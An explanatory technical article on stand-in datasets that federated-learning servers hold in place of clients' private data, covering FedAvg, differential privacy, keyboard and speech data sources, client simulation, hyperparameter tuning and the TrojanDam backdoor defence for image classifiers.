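# Server-held shadow datasets for training on private data

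## What is a server-held shadow dataset?

A server-held shadow dataset is a set of examples that the party running a machine-learning system keeps on its own computers and uses in place of private data it cannot look at. Such datasets are needed mostly in federated learning, which trains a single model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. The owners are the *clients*, and the party that coordinates them is the *server*. Researchers use half a dozen names for these datasets and reserve "shadow dataset" for one particular kind, so *stand-in dataset* is the safer general term.

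A phone keyboard suggests the next word better when its training text is closer to what people really type. But people type passwords and private messages, so the company that makes the keyboard has good reason not to collect that text. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning with this case in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They pointed out that the language of chats and text messages differs a good deal from Wikipedia and other text that a company can easily get. Another substitute is old user data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy regulations restricted the developers of the SwiftKey keyboard to user data from 2018 or earlier until a formal privacy method let them train on newer typing. Google's keyboard, Gboard, combines training on users' phones with machine-written text held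 on the server, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. It runs in rounds. For phones, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a typical range of 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. One round goes like this:

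1. The server selects some clients from those available, for example phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. It sends them the current global model, whose parameters are wₜ.
3. Each client k trains that model on its own nₖ examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error grows fastest), moves the parameters a short step the other way, and repeats, often for several passes over its data.
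4. The client sends back its *client update* Δₖ, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the wₜ it received.
5. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the global model.

With n for the total number of examples held by the clients in the round, the last step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50. A client with 100 examples reports a change of +0.20, and a client with 300 examples reports −0.10. Weighted by their shares of the examples, 0.25 and 0.75, the changes add up to 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025, so the parameter ends at 0.475. This is closer to the 0.40 that the larger client's change alone would give than to the 0.70 that the smaller client's would give.

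After a plain round of this kind, the server has the global model, each client's update and each client's example count. It does not have the examples, their labels or the share of examples in each class. In some deployments, the server receives even less. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained two of their models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of many clients' updates.

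The server doesn't receive the private data, but it may be able to work out some of it from the updates that clients send. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a very simple model treats a text as a bag of words, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user entered. Private data is harder to recover from the updates of dense neural networks, but attacks are still possible.

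The hidden data no longer always stays on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Gboard system in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected server hardware. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and the operator receives only what those programs release. The same hardware can run evaluations on the real data, so they don't require a stand-in dataset, but an engineer who wants to read examples still needs one.

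### Clients whose data differ

Most machine-learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same source. Federated data rarely meet this assumption. Let Pᵢ(x, y) be the distribution of client i's inputs x and labels y. Clients are *non-IID* when these distributions differ between clients, as when one person writes about football and another about tax law. McMahan and colleagues allow for the extreme case, in which the loss on one client's data is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss on all clients' data.

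Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Value of Decentralized Data*, simulated clients with very lopsided data and compared each client's update with the size-weighted average of all the updates. Some updates pointed in the opposite direction to the average. An update that looks wrong may therefore come from an honest client with unusual data, which makes it harder for the server to screen updates.

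A stand-in dataset usually has to represent the clients' *combined* data, the mixture

P(x, y) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Pₖ(x, y)

taken over all the clients. *Mismatch* is the difference between this mixture and the distribution of the stand-in dataset. It is a separate matter from the clients' differences among themselves. If one client holds only pictures of cats and another an equal number of pictures of dogs, a stand-in dataset that is half cats and half dogs can match the mixture perfectly and still resemble neither client.

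The mixture is also less fixed than the formula implies. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, so the clients available at any hour come disproportionately from certain longitudes. Daly and colleagues report that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed during 38 days of training a Japanese model on Gboard's older system. They also report that the server was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular times. Even a faithful copy of all Japanese users' typing would therefore have differed from the data that trained the model.

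### Differential privacy

Keeping data on the phone limits who can read it. It does not limit what the finished model gives away, and a language model can memorise a rare phrase and later reproduce it. Differential privacy (DP) addresses that second risk. It is a property of the training procedure: adding or removing one record must barely change the odds of any outcome. In the definition that *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) sets out, a randomised procedure A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

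P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so every record is protected but the model learns nothing. At ε = 0.1 one record can raise the probability of an outcome by at most about 11 percent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. Developers of deep learning models often accept values up to 10, where the permitted factor is about 22,000 and the formal worst-case guarantee is therefore weak. In practice most systems use a slightly looser version that adds a small allowance, δ, to the probability limit. This δ should be far below one divided by the number of records.

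How much a given ε protects a person depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one training example, a person who contributes many examples gets much less protection than ε suggests. With 20 examples per person, a guarantee of ε = 2 per example weakens to ε = 40 per person. Gboard's developers therefore chose user-level privacy, which covers everything one user contributes. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the keyboard's first formal guarantee in production to February 2022, for a Spanish next-word model. That guarantee, like those of Daly and colleagues, uses zCDP, a related measure whose values can't be compared directly with ε.

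Federated systems usually provide the privacy guarantee by clipping updates and adding noise. Each client shrinks its update if it exceeds a set length, so that no one person can change the model much, and the server then adds random noise in proportion to that length. The noise makes the model less accurate. NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines on evaluating such guarantees in March 2025, and co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". This trade-off is one reason stand-in data appeal to people who train private models. A dataset built without using any client's records contains none of their private information to protect, so the server can train on it without adding noise or using any of the privacy budget.

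### What the server does with it

The first use is *pre-training*, in which the server trains the model on stand-in data before any client takes part, and federated training starts from the result. Xu and colleagues pre-trained a model for each of their Gboard language tasks on text from public web pages. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used large language models to filter and rewrite public text, and to write new text, so that the data would look more like phone typing.

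*Tuning* means choosing settings such as the step size or the number of local passes. Each choice needs trial runs, and a federated run can take days, so engineers may first try settings in a simulation on a stand-in dataset. Avent and colleagues describe two ways of *testing* the trained model: measuring it on standard datasets in the data centre, or sending it to held-out clients that score it on their own data. The second method uses the right distribution, but it normally returns only scores, so engineers can't see which examples the model got wrong.

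During training, the server can use a stand-in dataset to *judge client updates*, since attackers may control some clients and send updates designed to damage the model. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and gives less weight to client updates that point in a different direction. Zhu and colleagues use server data to search for the best weight for each update, and allow negative weights.

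*Distillation* transfers knowledge between models. The server runs the clients' models on a common set of inputs and trains the global model to reproduce their outputs, so the inputs don't need correct labels.

The last job is *hardening* the model against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen wrong output. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the global model on server-held images before each broadcast to occupy the parts of the network that the main task hardly uses and that attackers exploit.

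How closely the stand-in data must match the private data depends on its use. Pre-training probably needs the least exact match, because later training on the clients can correct a poor start. Testing needs one of the closest, because no later step corrects a misleading score, and that score may decide which model goes to users.

### The names and what they assume

The names overlap, and some describe where the data came from while others describe what the server does with them.

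| Name | What the name conveys | Assumed closeness to the clients' data |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can get the data, so the privacy guarantee need not cover them | None |
| Proxy | The data take the place of the real data in an experiment or in training | Some resemblance, often loose |
| Auxiliary | The data are an extra resource for the server | None fixed; each paper has to state its own |
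| Validation | The server measures models on the data | High, or the scores mislead |
| Root | The data are small, clean and labelled, and the server judges client updates by them | Moderate to high |
| Shadow | The current global model has labelled out-of-distribution samples | None |

Root and shadow datasets rest on opposite assumptions about the server's data. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the clients' overall distribution. Their mathematical guarantee has a stricter condition, that the server and every client sample from the same distribution, which non-IID clients violate even when the root dataset is perfect. Dai and colleagues assume that the server has no data from the clients' distribution. It can collect only *out-of-distribution* samples, which are images of classes that do not occur in the main task. The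 current global model gives each image a *pseudo-label*, the main-task class it predicts for that image. In privacy research, "shadow data" instead means data that an outsider gathers to imitate a model's training set, usually to attack the model.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A stand-in dataset can differ from the clients' data in its class proportions, in what its inputs look like, or in which label is correct for a given input. Surveys of federated learning describe the same differences between clients, and their examples also apply to stand-in datasets.

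A stand-in dataset can have different class proportions from the clients' data, which can make a model's score on it misleading. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, 2025) gives the example of identical cameras watching gardens in different countries, where the gardens in one country are unlikely to have cacti. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of roses and 50 percent of cacti. On a stand-in dataset with equal numbers of each, it scores 70 percent. If nine in ten of the clients' plants are roses and the rest are cacti, its real accuracy is 86 percent. The server could correct the score by reweighting the two classes, but it would need the clients' class proportions, which federated averaging does not report.

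The inputs in a stand-in dataset can look different from those in the private data. Avent and colleagues point out that in winter, parked cars have snow on them in only some parts of the United States. A stand-in dataset of summer photographs has the right labels and may have the right share of cars, but it can't show how the model handles snow-covered cars. Reweighting can't fix this, because the dataset has no pictures of them.

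*The same input can have different correct labels.* *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) gives the example of handwritten digits, where one person's 1 can resemble another person's 7. If the stand-in dataset labels that shape 7, the model learns the wrong answer for everyone who writes a 1 that way, and more data with the same labels reinforces the error. When clients disagree about the shape, no single label will suit them all. Avent and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a separately adapted model for each client.

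Real data probably mix all three. As Avent and colleagues noted in 2019, most studies create artificial clients by splitting one existing dataset according to its labels, so experiments mainly test different class proportions and largely omit the other two kinds. Out-of-distribution images fit none of these three kinds. A photograph of a camel has no correct label in a task whose classes are cars, ships and birds, so any label it gets cannot come from ground truth.

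## What real data can a server collect in place of its clients' data?

A company that wants to train on private data usually has some data of its own. Zhu and colleagues call this a *hybrid data regime*, in which the server holds some data and the clients keep a much larger amount. The server's data may come from a public dataset that covers the clients' task, from examples the company gathered to check its product, or from clients who shared data in return for a reward. Zhu and colleagues use such examples to argue that the situation is common. They don't count real systems, but published accounts of keyboards and voice assistants fit their claim.

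### Where the data come from

Public datasets are the easiest source, but they over-represent people who publish and what those people choose to publish. Forum comments, for example, are written for strangers, while most phone typing is for friends. Sonos, which makes smart speakers, describes a similar problem with speech in *Reproducing On-Device Data Accurately for Private-by-Design Voice Control*. Headset and other close-microphone recordings are abundant online and easy to crowd-source, but people talk to a smart speaker from across the room, often over the music it is playing. The main mismatch is therefore in how the recordings sound, and more headset recordings won't remove it. Public data also age. *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that speech models go stale as new terms come into use.

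A company can also pay its own employees or a vendor's contractors to produce or label examples. For *keyword spotting*, the detection of a set phrase in speech, *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (2022) describes server data made up of recordings from vendors, audio from YouTube videos and logged utterances. Employees probably over-represent working-age adults who know the product and speak the languages of the company's offices, and children will be missing. Whoever hands out the recording tasks also decides how common each phrase is, so class proportions can be wrong. Paid labellers have to guess what a speaker meant, which can introduce the third kind of mismatch, a different correct label for the same input. Zhou and colleagues avoid this guess by learning from corrections that users make on their own devices.

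One advantage of paid collection is that it can supply examples that are missing or rare in the clients' data. In the keyword-spotting system, the rules for storing audio on devices excluded sounds that were obviously not the keyword. The finished model still has to ignore such sounds, and the server's recordings could supply them. *Jointly Learning from Decentralized (Federated) and Centralized Data to Mitigate Distribution Shift* (2021) makes the same point about risky situations that users rarely encounter but that a model must handle very accurately. In these cases, a stand-in dataset that exactly matched the clients' stored data would have the same gaps.

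Data from consenting users come closest to real use. Google says it trains most of its speech models on audio that users have explicitly agreed to share, and that human reviewers label a portion of it. But people who agree may differ from people who refuse, and the company usually collects only part of what consenting users do. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) allows a direct comparison, because Gboard's developers had both shared logs and federated access to text on phones. The logs came from US English users who had agreed to share snippets typed in Google's own apps. Web input made up 35 percent of the logs but 5 percent of the text on phones. Social media apps made up 16 percent of the text on phones but were not a category in the logs.

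The developers trained the same small network once on the logs and once on phones. The table gives the share of words for which the network's top suggestion was right. The rate is lower in live use, partly because it includes suggestions shown to people who then typed nothing.

| Where the developers measured it | Trained on logs | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logs | 16.5% | 16.4% |
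| Text on users' phones | 15.0% (±0.5) | 15.8% (±0.3) |
| Live use | 5.76% (±0.03) | 5.82% (±0.03) |

On the logs, the two models look equally good. On phones, the federated model was ahead by 0.8 percentage points, even though it had processed 600 million sentences and the other model 7.5 billion. An engineer with only the logs would have missed that difference. But the difference is small, and users clicked on the two models' suggestions at practically the same rate. The two training runs also used different optimisation methods, so the data may not explain all of the difference.

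Gboard's logs were also client data stripped of sensitive content. The developers removed personally identifiable information and cut the text into short phrases, which left sentences averaging 4.1 words. Names, addresses and long messages are a normal part of typing, and a model's score on stripped text can't show how well it handles them. Filters can also exclude some people's text. For an emoji model, *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019) kept only logged sentences that a language detector confidently labelled as English, which left roughly 370 million snippets, about 11 million of them containing an emoji. The filter probably under-represents people who mix languages or use a lot of slang. Stripping doesn't provide differential privacy either, since an unusual phrase can identify its writer even without a name.

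### A pile of data without clients

Even a stand-in dataset with the right overall mixture usually lacks the division into clients that federated training depends on. Real clients with very different data send updates that point in different directions. If the server assigns its examples to simulated clients at random, each client gets roughly the same mix, so their updates are far more similar than real ones would be.

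Some public datasets keep the division of data by user. Reddit comments carry user IDs, and *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) used them to treat each user as a client. For data without IDs, researchers usually draw each simulated client's class proportions from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over sets of proportions. They have to guess its parameters, which control how much the clients differ, and a wrong guess can make the simulated clients much more or much less alike than the real ones.

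### The Mixture-of-Dirichlet-Multinomials method

Scott and Cahill (2024), in *Improved Modelling of Federated Datasets using Mixtures-of-Dirichlet-Multinomials*, replace the guess with an estimate from the real clients. The engineer picks one categorical feature, most often the class label. Each client i counts how many of its nᵢ examples fall into each category and so gets a list of counts cᵢ. The method assumes that there are K types of client and that every client's counts arise in this way:

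1. The client belongs to type k with probability τₖ.
2. Its number of examples n comes from that type's own distribution of sizes, πₖ.
3. Its class proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αₖ, one positive number per class.
4. Its n examples fall into the classes at random according to those proportions.

The relative sizes of a client type's α values set the average class proportions, and their sum, α₀, controls how alike the clients are. With α = (6, 3, 1), the three classes make up on average 60, 30 and 10 percent of a client's data. With α = (60, 30, 10), the averages are the same, but individual clients' proportions are much closer to them.

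For one type, the probability of the counts c, given n examples, is

P(c | n, α) = [Γ(α₀) Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + α₀)] × Πⱼ Γ(cⱼ + αⱼ) / [Γ(αⱼ) Γ(cⱼ + 1)]

where j runs over the classes and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The full model adds up the types:

q(c, n) = Σₖ τₖ πₖ(n) P(c | n, αₖ)

The server has to find the values of τ, π and α that make the real clients' counts most probable, without seeing any one client's counts. Scott and Cahill do this with a version of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing each client's type and improving the description of the types. The types start with equal weights, and each client in a sample picks a type at random. It reports its size, its class proportions and the squares of those proportions under that type. The server works out starting values for π and α from the sums of these reports.

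In each later round, the server sends the current values to a group of clients. Client i calculates ωᵢₖ, the probability that it belongs to type k:

ωᵢₖ = τₖ πₖ(nᵢ) P(cᵢ | nᵢ, αₖ) / q(cᵢ, nᵢ)

It then reports these probabilities, its size weighted by them, and two further quantities for updating α. For counts, which are whole numbers, these can be written as

uᵢₖⱼ = ωᵢₖ × [1/αₖⱼ + 1/(αₖⱼ + 1) + … + 1/(αₖⱼ + cᵢⱼ − 1)]

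vᵢₖ = ωᵢₖ × [1/αₖ₀ + 1/(αₖ₀ + 1) + … + 1/(αₖ₀ + nᵢ − 1)]

with u equal to zero for a class the client doesn't have. The server needs only the sums over clients, so secure aggregation can hide the individual reports. It sets τₖ to the average of the ωᵢₖ, sets πₖ to the weighted distribution of sizes, and multiplies each αₖⱼ by Σᵢ uᵢₖⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢₖ. If the clients of a type hold more of class j than its current α implies, the ratio is above one and αₖⱼ rises.

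Suppose three phones hold four photos each, of food, pets or documents. The current estimate has two equally common types of phone, "home" with α = (6, 3, 1) and "work" with α = (1, 1, 8). Most of the formula cancels because the sizes, the weights and the sums of α are equal. Phone 1 has two photos of food, one of a pet and one of a document. Its home term is (6 × 7) × 3 × 1 = 126 and its work term is (1 × 2) × 1 × 8 = 16, so it is a home phone with probability 126/142, or 0.887.

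| | Food | Pets | Documents | Probability of "home" | Probability of "work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| Phone 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| Phone 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

The new weight of the home type is the average of its column, 0.635. The home type's α moves from (6, 3, 1) to about (6.3, 2.8, 1.4), mainly because phone 1 has a document, which was rather unlikely for a home phone under the old values.

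Once the estimates converge, the server can generate any number of simulated clients. For example, it might draw the home type, a size of four, and counts of three food photos, one pet photo and no document photos, then pick those photos at random from its own collection. If it instead assigned photos at random from a collection with the three phones' overall mix, the average phone would get 1.7 food photos, 1 pet photo and 1.3 document photos, which resembles neither type.

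The engineer still has to choose K. Since no client trains a model, the server can run the procedure for several values at once and test each fit on fresh clients. It keeps the value that makes those clients' counts most probable, or the smallest value if several are about equal. In a test with three true types, this method picked three even when Scott and Cahill fitted the model to only 100 clients. The updates are guaranteed to settle if they use all the clients, but they may not settle on the best fit.

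### How lifelike the simulated clients are

Scott and Cahill trained models on real clients and on simulated ones under many combinations of settings, and compared the final accuracies. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the simulated and real results differed by an average of 0.8 percentage points with fitted clients and 6.6 with randomly dealt ones. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from about 3,550 people, the average differences were 1.6 and 3.3 points. Random dealing nearly always overestimated the accuracy reached with real clients.

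FEMNIST is a fairer test than CIFAR10, because the "real" CIFAR10 clients were artificial and followed exactly the kind of mixture the method assumes. On FEMNIST, Scott and Cahill also tried simulated clients with exactly the real writers' character counts, which a server could not obtain without a privacy leak. These did about as well as the fitted clients, so the remaining error comes from something other than the counts. The cause is probably handwriting, since the method matches how many 7s a writer has but takes those 7s from any writer.

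In these comparisons, the server held the clients' own data with the IDs removed, so only the way the data was divided could differ. In a further test, 1,302 FEMNIST writers served as clients, and the server had only characters written by other people. The fitted clients again came much closer to the real ones than clients made by dividing the data at random. However, the server's images in that test were of the same kind as the clients', and a better division would not make up for the server having a different kind.

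An average gap in accuracy also doesn't show whether a simulation will lead an engineer to the right settings. The engineer would still choose the best setting if the simulation overestimated accuracy by six points for every setting, but could choose the wrong one if the estimates were only two points off and the errors favoured some settings over others.

### Choosing settings on the server

Settings such as the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size can determine whether a federated model works. *Training Speech Recognition Models with Federated Learning* (2020) found that careful tuning and added noise during training could make up for the quality lost when clients have different data. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) showed that trying several settings on the real clients and keeping the best can be unreliable, and compared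 this method with tuning on stand-in data.

They trained models with 128 random combinations of five settings on each of four datasets: CIFAR10, FEMNIST, and posts from Reddit and from the programming site Stack Overflow. They then simulated an engineer who tries 16 combinations and chooses one by the scores that clients report. When the scores came from a single client instead of all of them, the typical error of the chosen model rose by up to 8 percentage points on CIFAR10 and up to 2 on the other datasets. Scores from about 100 clients were enough to remove most of this added error.

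The error was far higher when the clients that reported scores tended to be those on which the model already did well. On CIFAR10, it could then reach 90 percent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. This can happen because some bad models make no mistakes on a few clients. For example, a model that labels every image a cat is always right for a client who has only cat pictures.

The scores themselves reveal something about the clients, and limiting this with differential privacy adds another source of error. Kuo and colleagues added random noise to each average accuracy, with a typical size of M / (ε × S) for M scores from S clients each. With 16 scores, 100 clients and ε = 1, that is 0.16, or 16 percentage points of accuracy. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.6, more than the whole range of possible accuracies. With ε = 1 and fewer than 1 percent of clients reporting, the search did about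 as well as picking a combination at random.

Tuning on stand-in data avoids all this noise. The server tries the 16 combinations on its own data and uses the best one for a single training run on the clients. The result depends on how closely the server's data matches the clients'. Settings transferred very well between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets, where the task and the type of network were the same. There, stand-in tuning could compete even with tuning on noiseless scores from the clients. With a badly matched dataset, the chosen settings could be worse than random ones.

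A poorly matched dataset can still be the better option if the clients' own reports are noisy enough. At ε = 1 with 1 percent of clients reporting, even Stack Overflow posts became a useful stand-in for choosing a handwriting model's settings, mainly because the reports were so noisy. Kuo and colleagues knew afterwards which stand-in had worked best, but an engineer would not, and they call for tools that could identify it in advance. Their stand-in datasets were also already divided into clients, so a company with one undivided collection would face the extra problem of dividing it, which Scott and Cahill address.

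More recently, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) tested whether settings carry over from ordinary to federated training (*Generalizable Hyperparameter Optimization for Federated Learning on Non-IID Cancer Images*). They tuned six image networks on pooled microscope images of either colon or ovarian tissue, then trained each network on simulated non-IID clients with both kinds of tissue. They report F1, a score that balances missed cancers against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model.

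The choice between colon and ovarian images mattered more for some networks than for others. For ResNet-50, the best learning rate on colon images was nine times the best one on ovarian images, yet the federated scores were almost the same, 0.949 and 0.953. For SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, the colon settings gave 0.908 and the ovarian settings 0.954. Averaging the two learning rates gave the best mean score over the six networks, 0.909 against 0.900 and 0.899, but the worst score for ResNet-50.

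These differences are hard to rely on. The two collections had 996 images, about 200 of them for testing, so a single image changes the accuracy by about half a percentage point. The clients' images also came from the same collections used for tuning, a closer match than most servers could get. No settings were tuned on the federated clients for comparison, so the results can't show how much accuracy the transferred settings lost.

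When no suitable stand-in data exists, clients can choose the settings among themselves. In *DP-Hype* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025), each client trains a model alone with every candidate setting and votes for a few of them. The server learns only the noisy total of the votes. Because each client has a limited number of votes, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of candidates, unlike in Kuo and colleagues' simple scheme. But every client needs enough data and computing power to train alone, so the method suits hospitals better than phones. The clients' data must also be similar enough for one setting to suit most of them. A client training alone also can't directly test settings that matter only when clients train together, such as how many should take part in each round.

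## Can images of unrelated things stand in for the main task?

A server that has no examples of the clients' task can usually get images of something else. If the clients have photographs of ships, birds and horses, the server can download photographs of apples, chairs and camels. TrojanDam, the backdoor defence that Dai and colleagues proposed in April 2025, uses such out-of-distribution images in two ways. Most of them fill the spare capacity that attackers exploit, and the rest form the shadow dataset, which replaces main-task data. The defence works well in its published tests, but how much the shadow dataset contributes is unclear because Dai and colleagues report no run without it.

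### Why the defence needs main-task data

A large network has many more parameters than its main task requires. Honest training changes a small share of them a lot and most of the others very little. Dai and colleagues call the little-used ones *redundant neurons*. An attacker who controls one client can store a backdoor there, and it survives averaging because the honest clients' updates barely change those parameters. *Backdoor accuracy* is the share of images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. In one test, an attack that avoided the parameters most active in honest training reached a backdoor accuracy of 66.4 percent within 80 rounds, more than twice that of an ordinary attack.

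In TrojanDam, the server trains the model's spare parameters on extra images with random labels before each broadcast to clients. Honest clients' updates then also change these parameters, so they work against the attacker's changes when the server averages all the updates.

Dai and colleagues first tried the idea on one computer that held real main-task data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs alone, on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 photographs alone, and on a mixture of the two. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred other classes. After training, they computed each parameter's gradient on the same CIFAR-10 images to measure how strongly that parameter affected the main task. Training on the mixture left about 800 parameters with gradients around 0.07 and more than 200 with gradients around 0.1. Training on either dataset alone left almost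 none that high.

The unrelated images therefore worked only when combined with main-task images, which a federated server does not have. TrojanDam uses the shadow dataset in place of main-task images.

### Labels from the model itself

The current global model assigns pseudo-labels to the shadow images, so a camel may be labelled as a horse or a deer. The server picks the same number of images for each class, so a set of 300 has 30 for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. It repeats the labelling every round because the model keeps changing.

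Dai and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, make overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. These networks also tend to place such inputs close to main-task examples in *feature space*, the space of values a network computes just before its final layer. For both claims they cite *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which supports the claim about confidence but did not measure distances in feature space.

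A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Suppose we take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α. Beyond some point αx stays in a single region, so each class score follows a straight line, and the class with the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit. The network converts the scores fₖ into confidences with the softmax function:

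confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the leading class a confidence of 73 percent, and scores of 10 and 5 give it 99.3 percent. Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every x, the confidence approaches 100 percent as α grows, as long as no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. They therefore also measured the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 when it was given other images. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a confidence of 0.10.

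| Images | Average confidence in the top class |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 |
| House numbers | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 0.757 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 |

A network's overconfidence on unrelated images does not show which of them would make good shadow data. Noise got higher confidence than CIFAR-100 photographs, yet Dai and colleagues found noise unusable as shadow data. High confidence also doesn't mean that an image is close to the training data. The inputs in the theorem are far from the training data, and the network's confidence rises as they move further away. The network's final layer is also linear, so an image can lie well beyond all the real horses in feature space and still be classified as a horse with very high confidence.

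The direct evidence that CIFAR-100 images can lie close to CIFAR-10 images is a plot of feature space. Dai and colleagues took 300 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each of six classes, and paired each with a CIFAR-100 image that a well-trained model gave the same label. Images with the same label formed clusters. Some clustering was inevitable, because the model's final layer computes the class from the features, so images with the same predicted class must lie in the same part of the space. The plot also shows features from a well-trained model, whereas in the experiments TrojanDam starts when main-task accuracy is only about 78 percent. Comparing the gradients from shadow images and real ones would have been a better test, since TrojanDam trains on those gradients.

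### One round of TrojanDam

With the settings that Dai and colleagues use by default, a round goes like this:

1. *Refresh the flood data.* The server has 800 unrelated images for filling the spare parameters. It adds fresh random noise to each one, between −0.5 and 0.5 per pixel value, and gives it a random main-task label. The model therefore has something new to learn every round.
2. *Relabel the shadow data.* The current global model labels the 300 shadow images.
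3. *Select key kernels.* A kernel is a small block of weights that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. The server computes the model's gradient on the flood and shadow data together, then on the shadow data alone, and averages the difference over each kernel's weights. It takes kernels from the top of this ranking until they make up 15 percent of the parameters outside the final layer.
4. *Train the key kernels.* The server trains on both datasets but changes only the selected kernels and the scaling values attached to them.
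5. *Restore the batch-norm statistics.* Batch-norm layers standardise the signals inside a network with a running mean and variance of the data they have processed. The server puts back the values from before step 4.
6. *Broadcast.* The clients train the hardened model on their own data and return their updates.
7. *Clip and average.* The server shortens every update that is longer than the average length, then averages them all with equal weight.

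A kernel ranks high in step 3 if the random labels would change it much more than the shadow labels would. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that a backdoor is easy to plant there and that the main task hardly depends on that kernel. The published formula keeps the sign of each difference, so positive and negative differences within a kernel can cancel out.

In step 4, the server minimises

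L = L_task(w′) + λ ‖w′ − Gᵗ‖

where L_task is the usual classification loss, Gᵗ is the global model at the start of the round, w′ is the version in training, and λ = 0.8. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

For the clipping in step 7, suppose three updates have lengths 1, 1 and 4. Their average length is 2, so the server halves the third and leaves the other two unchanged.

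Training only the key kernels makes the defence take effect sooner. In the single-computer test, 1,000 unrelated images activated more than 140,000 parameters after 100 rounds. After 30 rounds, they had activated only about 20,000, less than half as many as 300 images had. Training only the key kernels roughly doubled the number that 300 images activated, and this variant was ahead of every other after eight rounds.

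Step 5 matters most when the server's images look very different from the clients'. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), an earlier defence from two of the same researchers, measured this on CIFAR-10. Restoring the statistics raised main-task accuracy from 72.7 to 87.0 percent when the server trained on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and from 69.6 to 85.2 percent when it trained on random noise. The difference was negligible for CIFAR-100 images.

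### How well it suppresses backdoors

Dai and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the main tests, CIFAR-10 was the task and CIFAR-100 supplied both the flood and the shadow images. The clients' class proportions differed only mildly. The server began the defence in round 400. From round 430, one of the ten clients in every round was malicious, and in most tests the attack lasted 600 rounds. The table gives the results for one combination of attack and trigger.

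| Defence | How it works | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | Shortens long updates | 78.73% | 89.69% |
| FLAME | Rejects updates that point in unusual directions | 89.02% | 87.69% |
| FLTrust | Weights updates by their agreement with the server's own | 77.05% | 90.36% |
| BackdoorIndicator | Rejects updates that fail a planted test | 43.32% | 90.46% |
| DeepSight | Groups updates by signs of the data behind them | 41.70% | 90.01% |
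| TrojanDam | Fills spare parameters in advance | 9.79% | 88.50% |

With ten classes, 9.79 percent is about what random guessing would give. FLAME did worse than clipping alone, probably because it rejected honest updates and missed the malicious ones, which then counted for more in the average. Li and Dai had observed the same effect.

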